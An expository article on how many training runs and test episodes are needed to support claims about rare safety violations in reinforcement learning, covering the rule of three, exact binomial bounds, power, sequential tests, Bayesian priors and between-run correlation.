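# Statistical power of few-seed experiments for claims about rare safety violations

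## Safety claims, training runs and test episodes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns to each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Agents act in episodes, which run from a starting state to an end, such as a simulated robot's thousand steps through an obstacle course. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the policy to avoid certain harms, such as collisions, excess speed or an overheated reactor.

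Papers in this field usually base safety claims on fairly small experiments. Researchers train their method three to ten times and run each finished policy for tens or hundreds of episodes. A test of that size will show a crash if the policy crashes in one episode in ten, but may well show none if it crashes in one in a thousand. How much that matters depends on what the paper claims, because "safe" can mean several different things.

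### Cost and its limit

Most researchers record an agent's reward for doing the task separately from its cost for doing harm. They do this because subtracting a penalty from the reward for each harm often fails to make the agent careful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that with a penalty of 100 for a collision, an agent may still collide if it expects to earn more than 100 in reward elsewhere. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed making this separation the field's standard formalism, and it largely became the standard.

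The formal object is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost c ≥ 0 for each step and a limit d. Write R for the total reward of an episode and C for its total cost. The problem is then to find the policy that

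maximises E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E stands for the expected value, the average over an unlimited number of episodes.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) is the most widely used set of simulated robot tasks for such methods. An episode typically lasts 1,000 steps, and each step the robot spends inside a hazard or above its speed limit typically counts as one violation. The customary limit is an average of 25 violations per episode. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library of standard methods, uses this limit as the target for a safe policy, as does *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster benchmark of the same type. A policy can therefore count as safe even if it is in violation for 2.5% of its steps on average.

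Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the constraint on average cost does not guarantee a cost below d in every episode, and that anyone checking it must estimate the average from a finite number of episodes. The constraint is also loose for rare events. Since costs cannot be negative, an average of 25 allows up to 2.5% of episodes to cost 1,000, or up to a quarter of them to cost 100. It does not limit the share of episodes with some cost.

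A limit on the average number of unsafe steps per episode can guarantee that violations are rare, but only if the limit is very small. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint, including a direct cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. That probability is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same relation and, in the simplest case, caps the expected number of unsafe steps at the acceptable violation probability. For a violation rate of one in a thousand, the cap is 0.001 steps per episode, while the customary limit is 25,000 times higher.

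A cap on the average number of unsafe steps per episode is not equivalent to a cap on the fraction of episodes with a violation. Suppose both caps are 0.001. A policy that enters the hazard in one episode out of 2,000 and stays there for 100 steps averages 0.05 unsafe steps per episode. It breaks the first cap, although its violation rate is only half of what the second allows. The two constraints are equivalent when the limit is exactly zero, which *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets for the methods it compares, provided that costs are non-negative. A true average of zero then rules out costly episodes, but an observed average of zero does not, because a finite number of test episodes can miss rare violations.

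### Two kinds of seed

Computers generate random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and reinforcement learning experiments use seeds in both training and testing. The seed of a training run fixes the neural network's initial weights, the agent's random choices while it learns, and often the random events in its environment. With a different training seed, the same method and settings produce a different policy, sometimes a much worse one. The seed of a test episode is used after training and fixes conditions such as the starting position or the layout of the hazards, while the policy stays the same.

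*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) borrows an analogy from animal research, in which a trained agent is like one rat and the algorithm with all its settings is like a subspecies of rat. Sending one rat through a maze a thousand times gives a very good picture of that rat but shows hardly anything about how much rats of its subspecies differ.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) follow the usual design. They train most methods from three seeds and run each trained policy for 100 episodes, using a separate series of seeds for the episodes. Their simulated driving study from the same year, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trains each method ten times on the hardest setting and tests each policy on 50 episodes. This gives 500 episodes per method but only ten independently trained policies. *Measuring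 the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed separate measures for variation across training runs and variation across repeated trials of a fixed policy. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) also separates the two.

### Four claims behind the word "safe"

The most common claim is that average cost, meaning the mean of the test episodes' total costs, is under the limit. In Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, for example, a policy counts as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25.

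A paper may instead claim that violations are rare. For this it needs a definition of a violation and a count of the episodes that meet it. The count does not reflect how costly each violation was. Definitions vary widely. In the driving study, an episode is a violation if its cost exceeds 25 and a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100. On the hardest setting, a standard method's policies had violations in 39.2% of episodes and catastrophes in 31.6%. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an episode is safe only if every state in it satisfies every constraint. A violation rate is nearly meaningless without its definition, because the same episodes can yield 0% under one definition and 100% under another.

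The claim that the worst episodes are mild depends only on the highest-cost episodes, so a test of ordinary size provides very little relevant data. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a stated worst fraction of episodes. With 100 test episodes and a fraction of one tenth, CVaR is the mean of ten numbers. Tetteh and Fleming measured it on a task in which a simulated robot pushes a box among hazards. Their method had an average cost of 20, within the limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to average cost on similar grounds, because it treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose looking at how many unsafe steps occur in a row.

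All of these can be policy-level claims, about one trained policy, and test episodes can support them. A developer who means to deploy that policy may need no other evidence. But most papers propose a method and claim that training with it reliably produces safe policies. The unit of evidence for this method-level claim is the training run. In a walking task from the same experiments, Tetteh and Fleming's method had a worst-tenth cost that averaged 10.7 over five training runs, less than half the limit, but one of the five policies exceeded the limit at 28.3. Tetteh and Fleming count a method as safe only if every run passes, so they did not count theirs as safe on this task, although it would have passed if judged by the average over runs.

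An experiment with too few training runs can miss bad policies, just as one with too few test episodes can miss bad episodes. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a standard algorithm, many times on a small navigation task and found that about 5% of the runs performed very badly. At that rate, a set of ten runs would include no bad ones about 60% of the time. They measured reward, not safety, but the arithmetic is the same for safety, and ten runs is a lot by the field's standards.

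### An average that hides rare large costs

A robot's policy might have a cost of 0 in 99% of episodes, where the robot avoids the hazards, and 1,000 in the other 1%, where it starts out stuck in a hazard and never leaves. Its average cost would be 10, well below the limit of 25. The table shows this policy and two others with the same average cost, the middle one taken from Tetteh and Fleming.

| Policy | Average cost | Episodes above 25 | Average of worst tenth | Chance that 128 episodes include none above 25 |
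|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every episode | 10 | 0% | 10 | certain |
| 100 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10% | 100 | about 1 in 720,000 |
| 1,000 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 1% | 100 | 28% |

The three policies have the same average cost. The average over the worst tenth of episodes distinguishes the harmless policy, but it is 100 for both of the others, because in the last row nine tenths of those episodes have zero cost. Only the average over the worst hundredth, 100 against 1,000, would distinguish those two, and in 128 episodes the worst hundredth is a single episode.

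The 28% in the last row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 128 times. It is the share of such tests in which the researchers would see no violations and an average cost of zero. In another 36% they would see exactly one failure and an average cost of about 8. The average cost really is under the limit, as both results suggest, but a reader who sees no violations would be wrong to conclude that the policy does not fail.

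Repeating the training helps most when many of the runs produce the flaw. If ten training runs all gave policies with this same 1% failure rate, the chance of seeing no failure in their 1,280 test episodes would be about three in a million. But if only one of the ten policies has the flaw, the chance of missing it is 28%, the same as with a single run. Even when the flaw shows, the other nine policies lower the average, and the true average cost over all ten is 1.

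### Confidence, false reassurance and power

A rate or an average from a test is an estimate, and another set of episodes or training runs would have given a different figure. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In the driving study, a new training method lowered the catastrophe rate on the hardest setting by 12.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 21.8. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Tetteh and Fleming obtained that interval by resampling whole training runs instead of single episodes, which is the right choice for a claim about a method because the interval then reflects how much the ten policies of each method differ from one another.

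For safety, usually only the upper end of the range matters, because the concern is that a policy is less safe than it looked. The 95% upper bound is the highest violation rate that the data do not exclude at 95% confidence. Even after a test with no violations, this bound is above zero, and it falls only with more episodes.

False reassurance occurs when an experiment passes something unsafe. It can happen with average cost as well as with rare violations. If the example policy's failure rate rises from 1% to 3%, its true average cost becomes 30, above the limit of 25. A test of 128 episodes will still show an average below 25, and the policy will pass the standard check, whenever the test contains three or fewer failures, which happens 46% of the time.

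Power is the probability that an experiment reaches the right positive conclusion when the claim is true. It is easy to neglect because researchers can always avoid false reassurance by making the test stricter. For example, they might claim that a policy violates its safety condition in fewer than 1% of episodes, and accept the claim only if 128 test episodes contain no violations. A policy with a true rate of 0.1% passes this test 88% of the time, but a policy with a true rate of exactly 1% also passes 28% of the time. If the researchers lengthen the test to 1,000 episodes and still allow no violations, the 1% policy almost never passes, but the 0.1% policy now fails 63% of the time because it usually produces at least one violation in that many episodes. They can fix this by changing the rule as well as the length. If they allow up to four violations in the 1,000 episodes, the 0.1% policy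 passes more than 99% of the time and the 1% policy about 3%.

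## Theory: how many test episodes bound one policy's violation rate

Each test episode of a finished policy either contains a violation or does not. If the policy's violation rate is p and the episodes are independent, the number of violations in n episodes follows a binomial distribution. This distribution is enough to calculate how many episodes are needed to support a claim about that policy's violation rate.

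### When a test shows no violations

Each episode is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would happen just 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any higher rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

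A similar problem arises in surgery. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. In robotics, where trials are slow, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

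Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean episodes needed to establish a given bound. A bound of 1% requires 299 clean episodes, 0.1% requires 2,995, and 0.01% requires 29,956. A hundred clean episodes, a common test size in this field, give a bound of 2.95%. These are one-sided 95% bounds. A two-sided 95% interval puts only 2.5% of the error on the upper side, so its upper end after a clean test is about 3.7/n.

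### When a test shows some violations

The usual textbook interval does not work when a test records no violations. It adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate, and both are zero, so the upper bound is zero however short the test. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warned medical researchers that the common approximate methods do not apply when the observed rate is zero. These methods are also inaccurate when violations are few. For one violation in 1,000 episodes, the textbook method gives an upper bound of 0.26%, while the exact method gives 0.47%.

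The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, extends the reasoning for a clean test. After k violations in n episodes, the upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer violations would occur just 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of n. For k = 0 the sum has only one term and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, reach the same two equations from control theory, where the technique is called the scenario approach.

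| Test episodes | 0 violations | 1 violation | 2 violations | 5 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% | 1.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% | 0.063% | 0.105% |

Observing one violation instead of none raises the bound by a little under 60%, much less than most readers would expect.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy with each of four standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and ran every policy for 10,000 episodes, which is at the bottom end of this table. One policy, for a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit, had no violations, and the paper reports an upper bound of 0.04%. (This is higher than the table's 0.03% because the paper used 90% confidence and divided the permitted error among nine test settings.) This is a strong result for a single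 policy, but it depends heavily on the definition of a violation, which here was a total cost above 100. The policy's average cost was 29.7, above the customary limit of 25.

### Statistical model checking

Computer scientists call this statistical model checking. They run a probabilistic system many times, record whether each run has some property, and put a confidence interval on the probability of that property. The alternative, calculating the probability exactly from all the system's states, is impractical when there are too many states. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for trained policies that Gros and colleagues published in 2022. The policy chooses actions in a formal model of the task, in their case a simplified car race in which the car must not hit a wall. Someone has to write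 the formal model, but the method works without access to the neural network's internals.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) found in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that many statistical model checking tools use intervals that miss the true value more often than they should. These include the textbook interval and two popular improvements on it, the Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals, which reach 95% coverage on average over all possible rates but not at every rate. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which has at least 95% coverage at every rate.

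Other tools use the Okamoto or Hoeffding bound, which is valid but needs far more episodes than the exact method because it doesn't account for rare events varying less from sample to sample than common ones. To get an upper bound of 0.1% from a test with no violations, it needs about 1.5 million episodes, 500 times as many as the exact method. *RECREG* (2026) uses a two-sided form of the bound inside a shield, a program that checks a policy's intended action and blocks it if it looks too dangerous. Its samples are paths through a learned model, so they require only computing time. The exact method is clearly better when test episodes require simulator hours or a real robot.

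### Why a clean test is a bad requirement

A test that allows no violations fails many safe policies, as the earlier example of a 1% claim showed. For a claim that the violation rate is below 0.1%, this test takes 2,995 episodes, and a policy with a rate of 0.05%, half the claimed limit, passes only 22% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, a policy would need a rate of about 0.0075%, roughly one-thirteenth of the limit.

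The remedy is again a longer test that tolerates some violations. The tests in the next table, one per row, all support the same claim with the same 5% risk of false reassurance, but their power differs.

| Violations allowed | Episodes needed (rounded) | Power if the true rate is 0.05% | Power if the true rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
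| 5 | 10,510 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 19,440 | 82% | above 99.9% |

An unsafe policy is no more likely to pass a test that allows 12 violations in nearly 20,000 episodes than one that allows none in 3,000. The right test length depends on how safe the researchers think their policy is. If they expect a tenth of the claimed rate, a test of 4,740 episodes that allows one violation is enough. If they expect a rate within a factor of two of the claim, they need the test of nearly 20,000 episodes, and the 3,000-episode test would probably be a waste of time.

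### Comparing two policies

Many papers claim that a new policy is safer than an old one, without a claim about the absolute rate of either. This takes more episodes still, because both rates are uncertain. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the usual approximation for the number of episodes per policy is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the normal-distribution values for the significance level and the power. *Physical AI* reports about 356 trials per policy to tell a success rate of 60% from one of 70%, and this formula gives nearly the same answer. For rare violations the numbers are far larger. It takes about 4,700 episodes per policy to tell 1% from 0.5%, and about 47,000 to tell 0.1% from 0.05%. In both cases the researchers should expect about 47 violations from the worse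 policy and 23 from the better one. It is the count of violations that settles the comparison, and the number of episodes is whatever it takes to collect them.

| Rate in question | Clean episodes to bound it | Episodes for 82% power if the true rate is half | Episodes per policy to tell it from half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,940 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 19,440 | 47,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 194,400 | 471,000 |

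Running both policies on the same scenarios can reduce the number of episodes needed. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) compares policies this way. Scenarios in which both policies succeed or both fail contribute nothing to the difference, so the analysis puts exact bounds on the probability that the new policy succeeds where the reference fails, and on the probability of the reverse. The reduction depends on how much the failures overlap. If the better policy fails only in scenarios where the worse one also fails, distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 1,600 episodes instead of 4,700. If the failures do not overlap at all, using the same scenarios does not reduce the number.

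Several comparisons in one paper give several chances of a false result. The standard remedy is to divide the permitted error probability among them, which raises the bound surprisingly little when a test finds no violations. *A particle swarm optimization with a reduced-subspace trust-region safeguard* (2026), a paper on tuning robot controllers, divides its 5% by 256 and tests each finished controller on 512 new scenarios from each of two sets of conditions. With no violations in 512 scenarios, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.58% without the division. Dividing by 256 raises it to 1.65%, less than three times as high.

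### Stopping when the results look good

All the figures so far assume that the researchers fixed the number of episodes in advance. Deciding whether to continue after seeing the results, which is tempting in practice, makes a false claim more likely. Suppose a team runs 2,995 episodes and claims a rate below 0.1% if there are no violations. If there is one violation, the team continues to 4,740 episodes and makes the claim if there are no more. If there are two by then, it continues to 6,290, and so on down the table of allowed violations. Each check on its own would pass a policy with a rate of exactly 0.1% about 5% of the time, but the team needs to pass only one. Such a policy passes at least one of the first three checks about 9% of the time, and at least one of the first six about 13% of the time.

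GS and colleagues tabulate the number of episodes needed to show with 90% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below 5%, from 45 episodes with no failures to 2,275 with 100 failures. They advise testers to extend a test only while certification still looks feasible. Giving up early on a failing policy doesn't add false claims, but a tester who checks at each sample size in the table until the policy passes will make false claims more often than 90% confidence allows.

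An ordinary confidence interval loses its guarantee entirely if the experimenter can keep collecting data indefinitely and stop at any time. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, explain why using the law of the iterated logarithm. A running average repeatedly deviates from the true value, and as the data grow, these deviations shrink slightly more slowly than the interval does. With probability one, the interval will therefore exclude the true value at some point, and the experimenter could stop there. They found that most earlier work on analysing Markov decision processes with unknown transition probabilities made the mistake of using ordinary intervals in this way.

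A simple repair is to schedule the checks in advance and divide the permitted error among them. With six checks at 0.83% each, the first requires about 4,790 clean episodes instead of 2,995. Budde and colleagues describe another valid approach, which allocates part of the permitted error to a pilot sample and uses the pilot's estimate to set the size of the main sample.

Sequential tests let researchers check the results after every episode. To test for a rate below 0.1%, they start with a score of 1, multiply it by 0.9995/0.999 after each clean episode, and halve it after each violation. Each factor is the outcome's probability at a rate of 0.05% divided by its probability at 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.1% or more, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Researchers can therefore claim a rate below 0.1% as soon as the score reaches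 20.

With no violations, the sequential test passes after about 5,990 episodes, and each violation adds about 1,390. A policy with a true rate of 0.05% eventually passes, after about 19,500 episodes on average, close to the length of the fixed test that allows 12 violations. A policy with a rate of 0.01% needs only about 7,000. When no violations occur, the sequential test therefore takes longer than a fixed test that allows none, but for policies that are safer than expected it is much shorter than the fixed test that allows 12. For comparisons between robot policies with 10 to 50 trials, *Physical AI* cites a sequential test that saves up to 32% of the trials at the same power.

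A confidence sequence runs a bet against every possible rate at once and, after each episode, keeps the rates whose bets have not reached 20. These rates form an interval, and with 95% probability every interval in the sequence contains the true rate. Kueffner and colleagues built several such sequences and other improvements into their tool, which needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the best earlier tool.

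### Starting from a prior

Bayesian statistics treats the violation rate as uncertain. The researcher starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible rates before the test, and updates it with the results to get a posterior. The usual prior for a rate is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen a violations in a + b episodes. After v violations in n test episodes, the posterior is Beta(a + v, b + n − v).

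Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, verify policies in this way, starting from the uniform prior Beta(1, 1). After n episodes without a violation, the posterior probability is 95% that the violation rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is nearly the same bound as the rule of three. They sample episodes until the posterior probability that the policy meets the requirement is either high enough to accept the policy or low enough to reject it.

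That procedure fails for rare violations. A uniform prior gives only a 0.1% chance that the violation rate is below 0.1%. If the required confidence is 95%, the condition for rejecting the policy is therefore met after the first episode, even if that episode is clean.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how widely the upper bound on a risk can vary with the choice of prior when no event has occurred. In its example, none of 167 patients given a new X-ray contrast agent had a serious reaction, while about 15 in 10,000 patients did with the old agent. The rule of three and the uniform prior both give an upper bound of 1.8%. The Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which statisticians also regard as neutral, gives about 1.1%, and other beta priors give bounds arbitrarily close to zero. A prior under which the new agent is probably about as risky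 as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%, gives an upper bound of 0.11%.

Winkler and colleagues take this as an argument for informative priors. Since no prior is neutral here, they think researchers should use what they know and say so openly. They also argue that an upper bound is not always the cautious choice, because using it in a further calculation can understate a danger. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% when they used the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% when they used the average rate from their own posterior.

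The case for an informative prior is weaker for a new reinforcement learning policy, because its record is rarely as solid as the old contrast agent's. Suppose researchers choose the prior Beta(1, 1000) because similar policies have been safe, and then run 100 clean test episodes. Their upper bound is 0.27%, against 2.9% with a uniform prior. But their bound would have been 0.30% without any test, so a reader who does not share their view of similar policies has learned almost nothing. A paper that uses such a prior should also report the bound under a uniform one. A Bayesian analysis also does not make it harmless to stop testing at a convenient moment, because the stopping rule affects the share of unsafe policies that pass, even though it does not change the posterior.

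### What the bounds assume

The binomial formula requires independent episodes. Suppose a test of 1,000 episodes uses only 20 different hazard layouts, 50 times each, and the layout alone decides whether the robot crashes. The test then has only 20 independent outcomes, so the bound after a test without crashes is 13.9% instead of 0.3%. *Physical AI* warns that trials on real robots can be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a long period of continuous running. Simulations can easily avoid this by drawing a new starting state and new noise for every episode, as GS and colleagues do. Pooling episodes from several training runs adds another correlation, because episodes from the same run share a policy.

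The policy must also stay fixed, and the researchers must not have chosen it for its results on the same episodes. Suppose they test ten saved versions of a policy for 100 episodes each, and each version has a true violation rate of 3%. The chance that at least one version shows no violations is 39%. If the researchers report only that version, they will state an upper bound of 2.95%, which is below the true rate. They can avoid this by testing the chosen version again on new episodes, as in the paper on robot controllers.

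Further training after the test also voids the bound, unless the change is tiny. Cloete and colleagues prove that if no action becomes more than α times as likely in any state, the bound grows by at most a factor of α^T over an episode of T steps. With 1,000 steps and α = 1.001, a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.27%. With α = 1.01, the factor is about 21,000, which makes the bound useless because it exceeds 100%.

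A bound applies only to the conditions of the test. In experiments by GS and colleagues, a simulated car trained without regard to cost violated its limit in 19.5% of 10,000 episodes, with an upper bound of 20.4%. When they changed the layout mildly, the rate was 90.9%, which no number of episodes in the original layout would have revealed. A change in conditions can also lower the rate. A four-legged robot had violations in 97.5% of its episodes under normal conditions, but in none of 10,000 when they added slight noise to its observations. Its rate of failure at the task also rose from 16% to 86%, and a robot that can barely walk is unlikely to break a speed limit. For this reason they count an episode as a failure if the robot either breaks the limit or fails at the task.

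Finally, the bound depends on how reliably violations are detected. If a detector misses half of them at random, n episodes with no detected violations give a bound of about 6/n instead of 3/n. More episodes can make up for random misses if the researchers know what fraction of violations the detector catches. But if the detector always misses a certain kind of violation, such as contact with an object that the simulator does not register, no number of episodes can bound the rate of that kind.

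## Theory: how many training runs support a claim about a method

A claim about a method must account for chance in both training and testing. A tester who has bounded one policy's violation rate still does not know what the next training run will produce.

### A model with two levels

In the simplest model, each training run produces a policy whose violation rate p is drawn from a distribution specific to the method. Each of the policy's m test episodes then independently has a violation with probability p. The distribution's mean, μ, is the method's average violation rate, and its spread shows how much the policies' rates differ.

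Two episodes from the same run tend to have similar outcomes because they share a policy. The within-run correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is the share of the variance in episode outcomes that comes from differences between runs:

ρ = Var(p) / [μ(1 − μ)].

It is 0 if every run produces the same rate, and 1 if every policy has a violation either always or never.

Medical statisticians know this structure from cluster randomised trials, in which whole hospitals or schools receive a treatment together. Here a training run corresponds to a hospital and a test episode to a patient. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) reviews ways to choose the sample size for such trials.

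Write σ² = μ(1 − μ) for the variance of one episode's outcome. The sum of m outcomes from one run has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their mean:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If episodes were independent, the variance of a run's mean over m episodes would be σ²/m. Because the episodes share a policy, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between episodes from the same run. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* (A'Hern, 2021) derives the same expression for repeated measurements on a patient. With a correlation of 0.35, measuring every patient twice reduces the variance as much as recruiting 48% more patients.

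For k runs of m episodes each, the effective sample size is therefore

km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

As m grows, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ but never reaches it. Suppose researchers train a method ten times, test each policy for 1,000 episodes, and ρ is 0.05. The inflation factor is 50.95, so the 10,000 episodes are worth about 196 independent ones. More testing of the same ten policies could not raise this above 200. With only 100 episodes per policy, the effective sample size would be 168, which is 86% as large for a tenth of the testing. Doubling the number of training runs, with the same number of episodes per policy, would double the effective sample size.

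### Why a small ρ can mislead

For rare violations, even a correlation of 0.05 implies large differences between runs. If the average violation rate is 1% and ρ = 0.05, the rates of individual policies have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the average. Most policies would have to be nearly free of violations and a few much worse.

Suppose one run in ten yields a bad policy and the other nine yield policies that never fail. If the bad policies fail in 10% of episodes, the method's average rate is 1%, ρ is 0.091, and ten runs provide no more information than 110 independent episodes. If the bad policies fail in only 1% of episodes, the average rate is 0.1%, ρ falls to 0.009, and the limit rises to 1,110 episodes. The higher limit doesn't help, because the rate to be estimated is ten times smaller. In both cases the standard error of the estimate is at least 95%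 of the rate.

For this reason, Rutterford and colleagues recommend planning with ρ for yes-or-no outcomes unless the proportion is very small. The alternative to ρ is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation between runs divided by the average rate. In this example it is 3 in both cases because it depends only on how many runs are bad, not on how often the bad policies fail.

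### When every run looks safe

Many claims about a method are claims about how often training produces an unacceptable policy. To test one, researchers set a maximum acceptable violation rate and count the trained policies that exceed it. Each run is then a single trial, so the formula behind the rule of three applies to runs instead of episodes. If all k runs are acceptable, the 95% upper bound on the method's share of unacceptable runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

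| Training runs, all acceptable | Upper bound on the share of bad runs | The same, if each run had only 100 clean episodes | Chance that all look acceptable if one run in five is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 99.6% | 51% |
| 5 | 45% | 71% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 41% | 11% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% | 1.2% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% | about 1 in 520,000 |

The second and fourth columns assume that the researchers recognise every bad policy. The third column drops that assumption and counts a policy as bad if it fails in at least 1% of episodes. A policy that fails in exactly 1% of episodes gets through 100 episodes without a violation 37% of the time. After three runs with 100 clean episodes each, the data are therefore compatible with a method whose policies nearly all fail in 1% of episodes. Testing each policy for more episodes can lower the values in the third column to those in the second, but not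 below them.

For decades, nuclear engineers have run simulations of reactor accidents 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and taken the highest value of an output such as peak temperature. They can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of all possible outcomes are no higher than that value. To cover 99% of outcomes with the same confidence, they need 299 runs. These numbers come from Wilks' formula, which the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced to the field in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017).

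Even when that guarantee holds, up to 5% of outcomes can be dangerous. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) illustrates this with an imaginary device that has 2,500 equally likely operating states, a few of which exceed a safety limit. In 45 of 100 repetitions, a sample of 90 states, more than the standard 59, included none over the limit. Similarly, 59 acceptable training runs do not show that a method never produces a bad policy. If a method failed as often as DQN did in Patterson and colleagues' study, where about 5% of runs went badly, 59 runs would include at least one bad run 95% of the time.

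Requiring every run to be acceptable also rejects many good methods. If the true share of bad runs is 1%, all 59 runs are acceptable only 55% of the time. As with episodes, researchers can fix this with a larger experiment that tolerates some failures. To support the same 5% claim, they can train 93 times and allow one bad run, which gives a power of 76%, or train 124 times and allow two, which gives 87%. Few groups can train that many times on a large simulation task, and without those runs they can't claim that training rarely fails.

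### What the runs imply about the average rate

Researchers may prefer to bound the method's average violation rate instead of the share of bad runs. That bound depends heavily on what they assume about how violation rates differ between runs. The next table gives the 95% upper bound after ten runs with 1,000 clean episodes each.

| Assumption about the violation rates of different runs | Upper bound on the method's average rate |
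|---|---|
| All are the same | 0.03% |
| They follow a beta distribution with ρ = 0.05 | 0.39% |
| Some runs share one bad rate, the others have a rate of zero, and ρ = 0.05 | 1.7% |
| No assumption | 26% |

In the last row, even if 26% of training runs produced policies that fail in every episode, ten runs would still miss them all 5% of the time. Nobody expects such a high rate from a sensible method, but the data do not exclude it. More episodes would reduce the first bound proportionally, the beta bound slowly, and the other two hardly at all. Putting the effective sample size of 196 into the formula for a clean test gives 1.5%, which is a reasonable rough figure but not a guaranteed bound.

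The 0.03% figure is a correct bound on the average rate of these ten policies, but a paper would be wrong to present it as a property of the method. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, faced the same choice of what to count when they evaluated a tool for detecting faults in the components of a simulated decision policy. They checked whether the tool would report a stable fault in a component that had none. It did so for 0 of 20 components, which gives a 95% upper bound of 13.9% on the false-report rate. They also counted each component once for every level of customer demand at which they could evaluate it, which gave 54 units, again with no false reports, and a bound of 5.4%.

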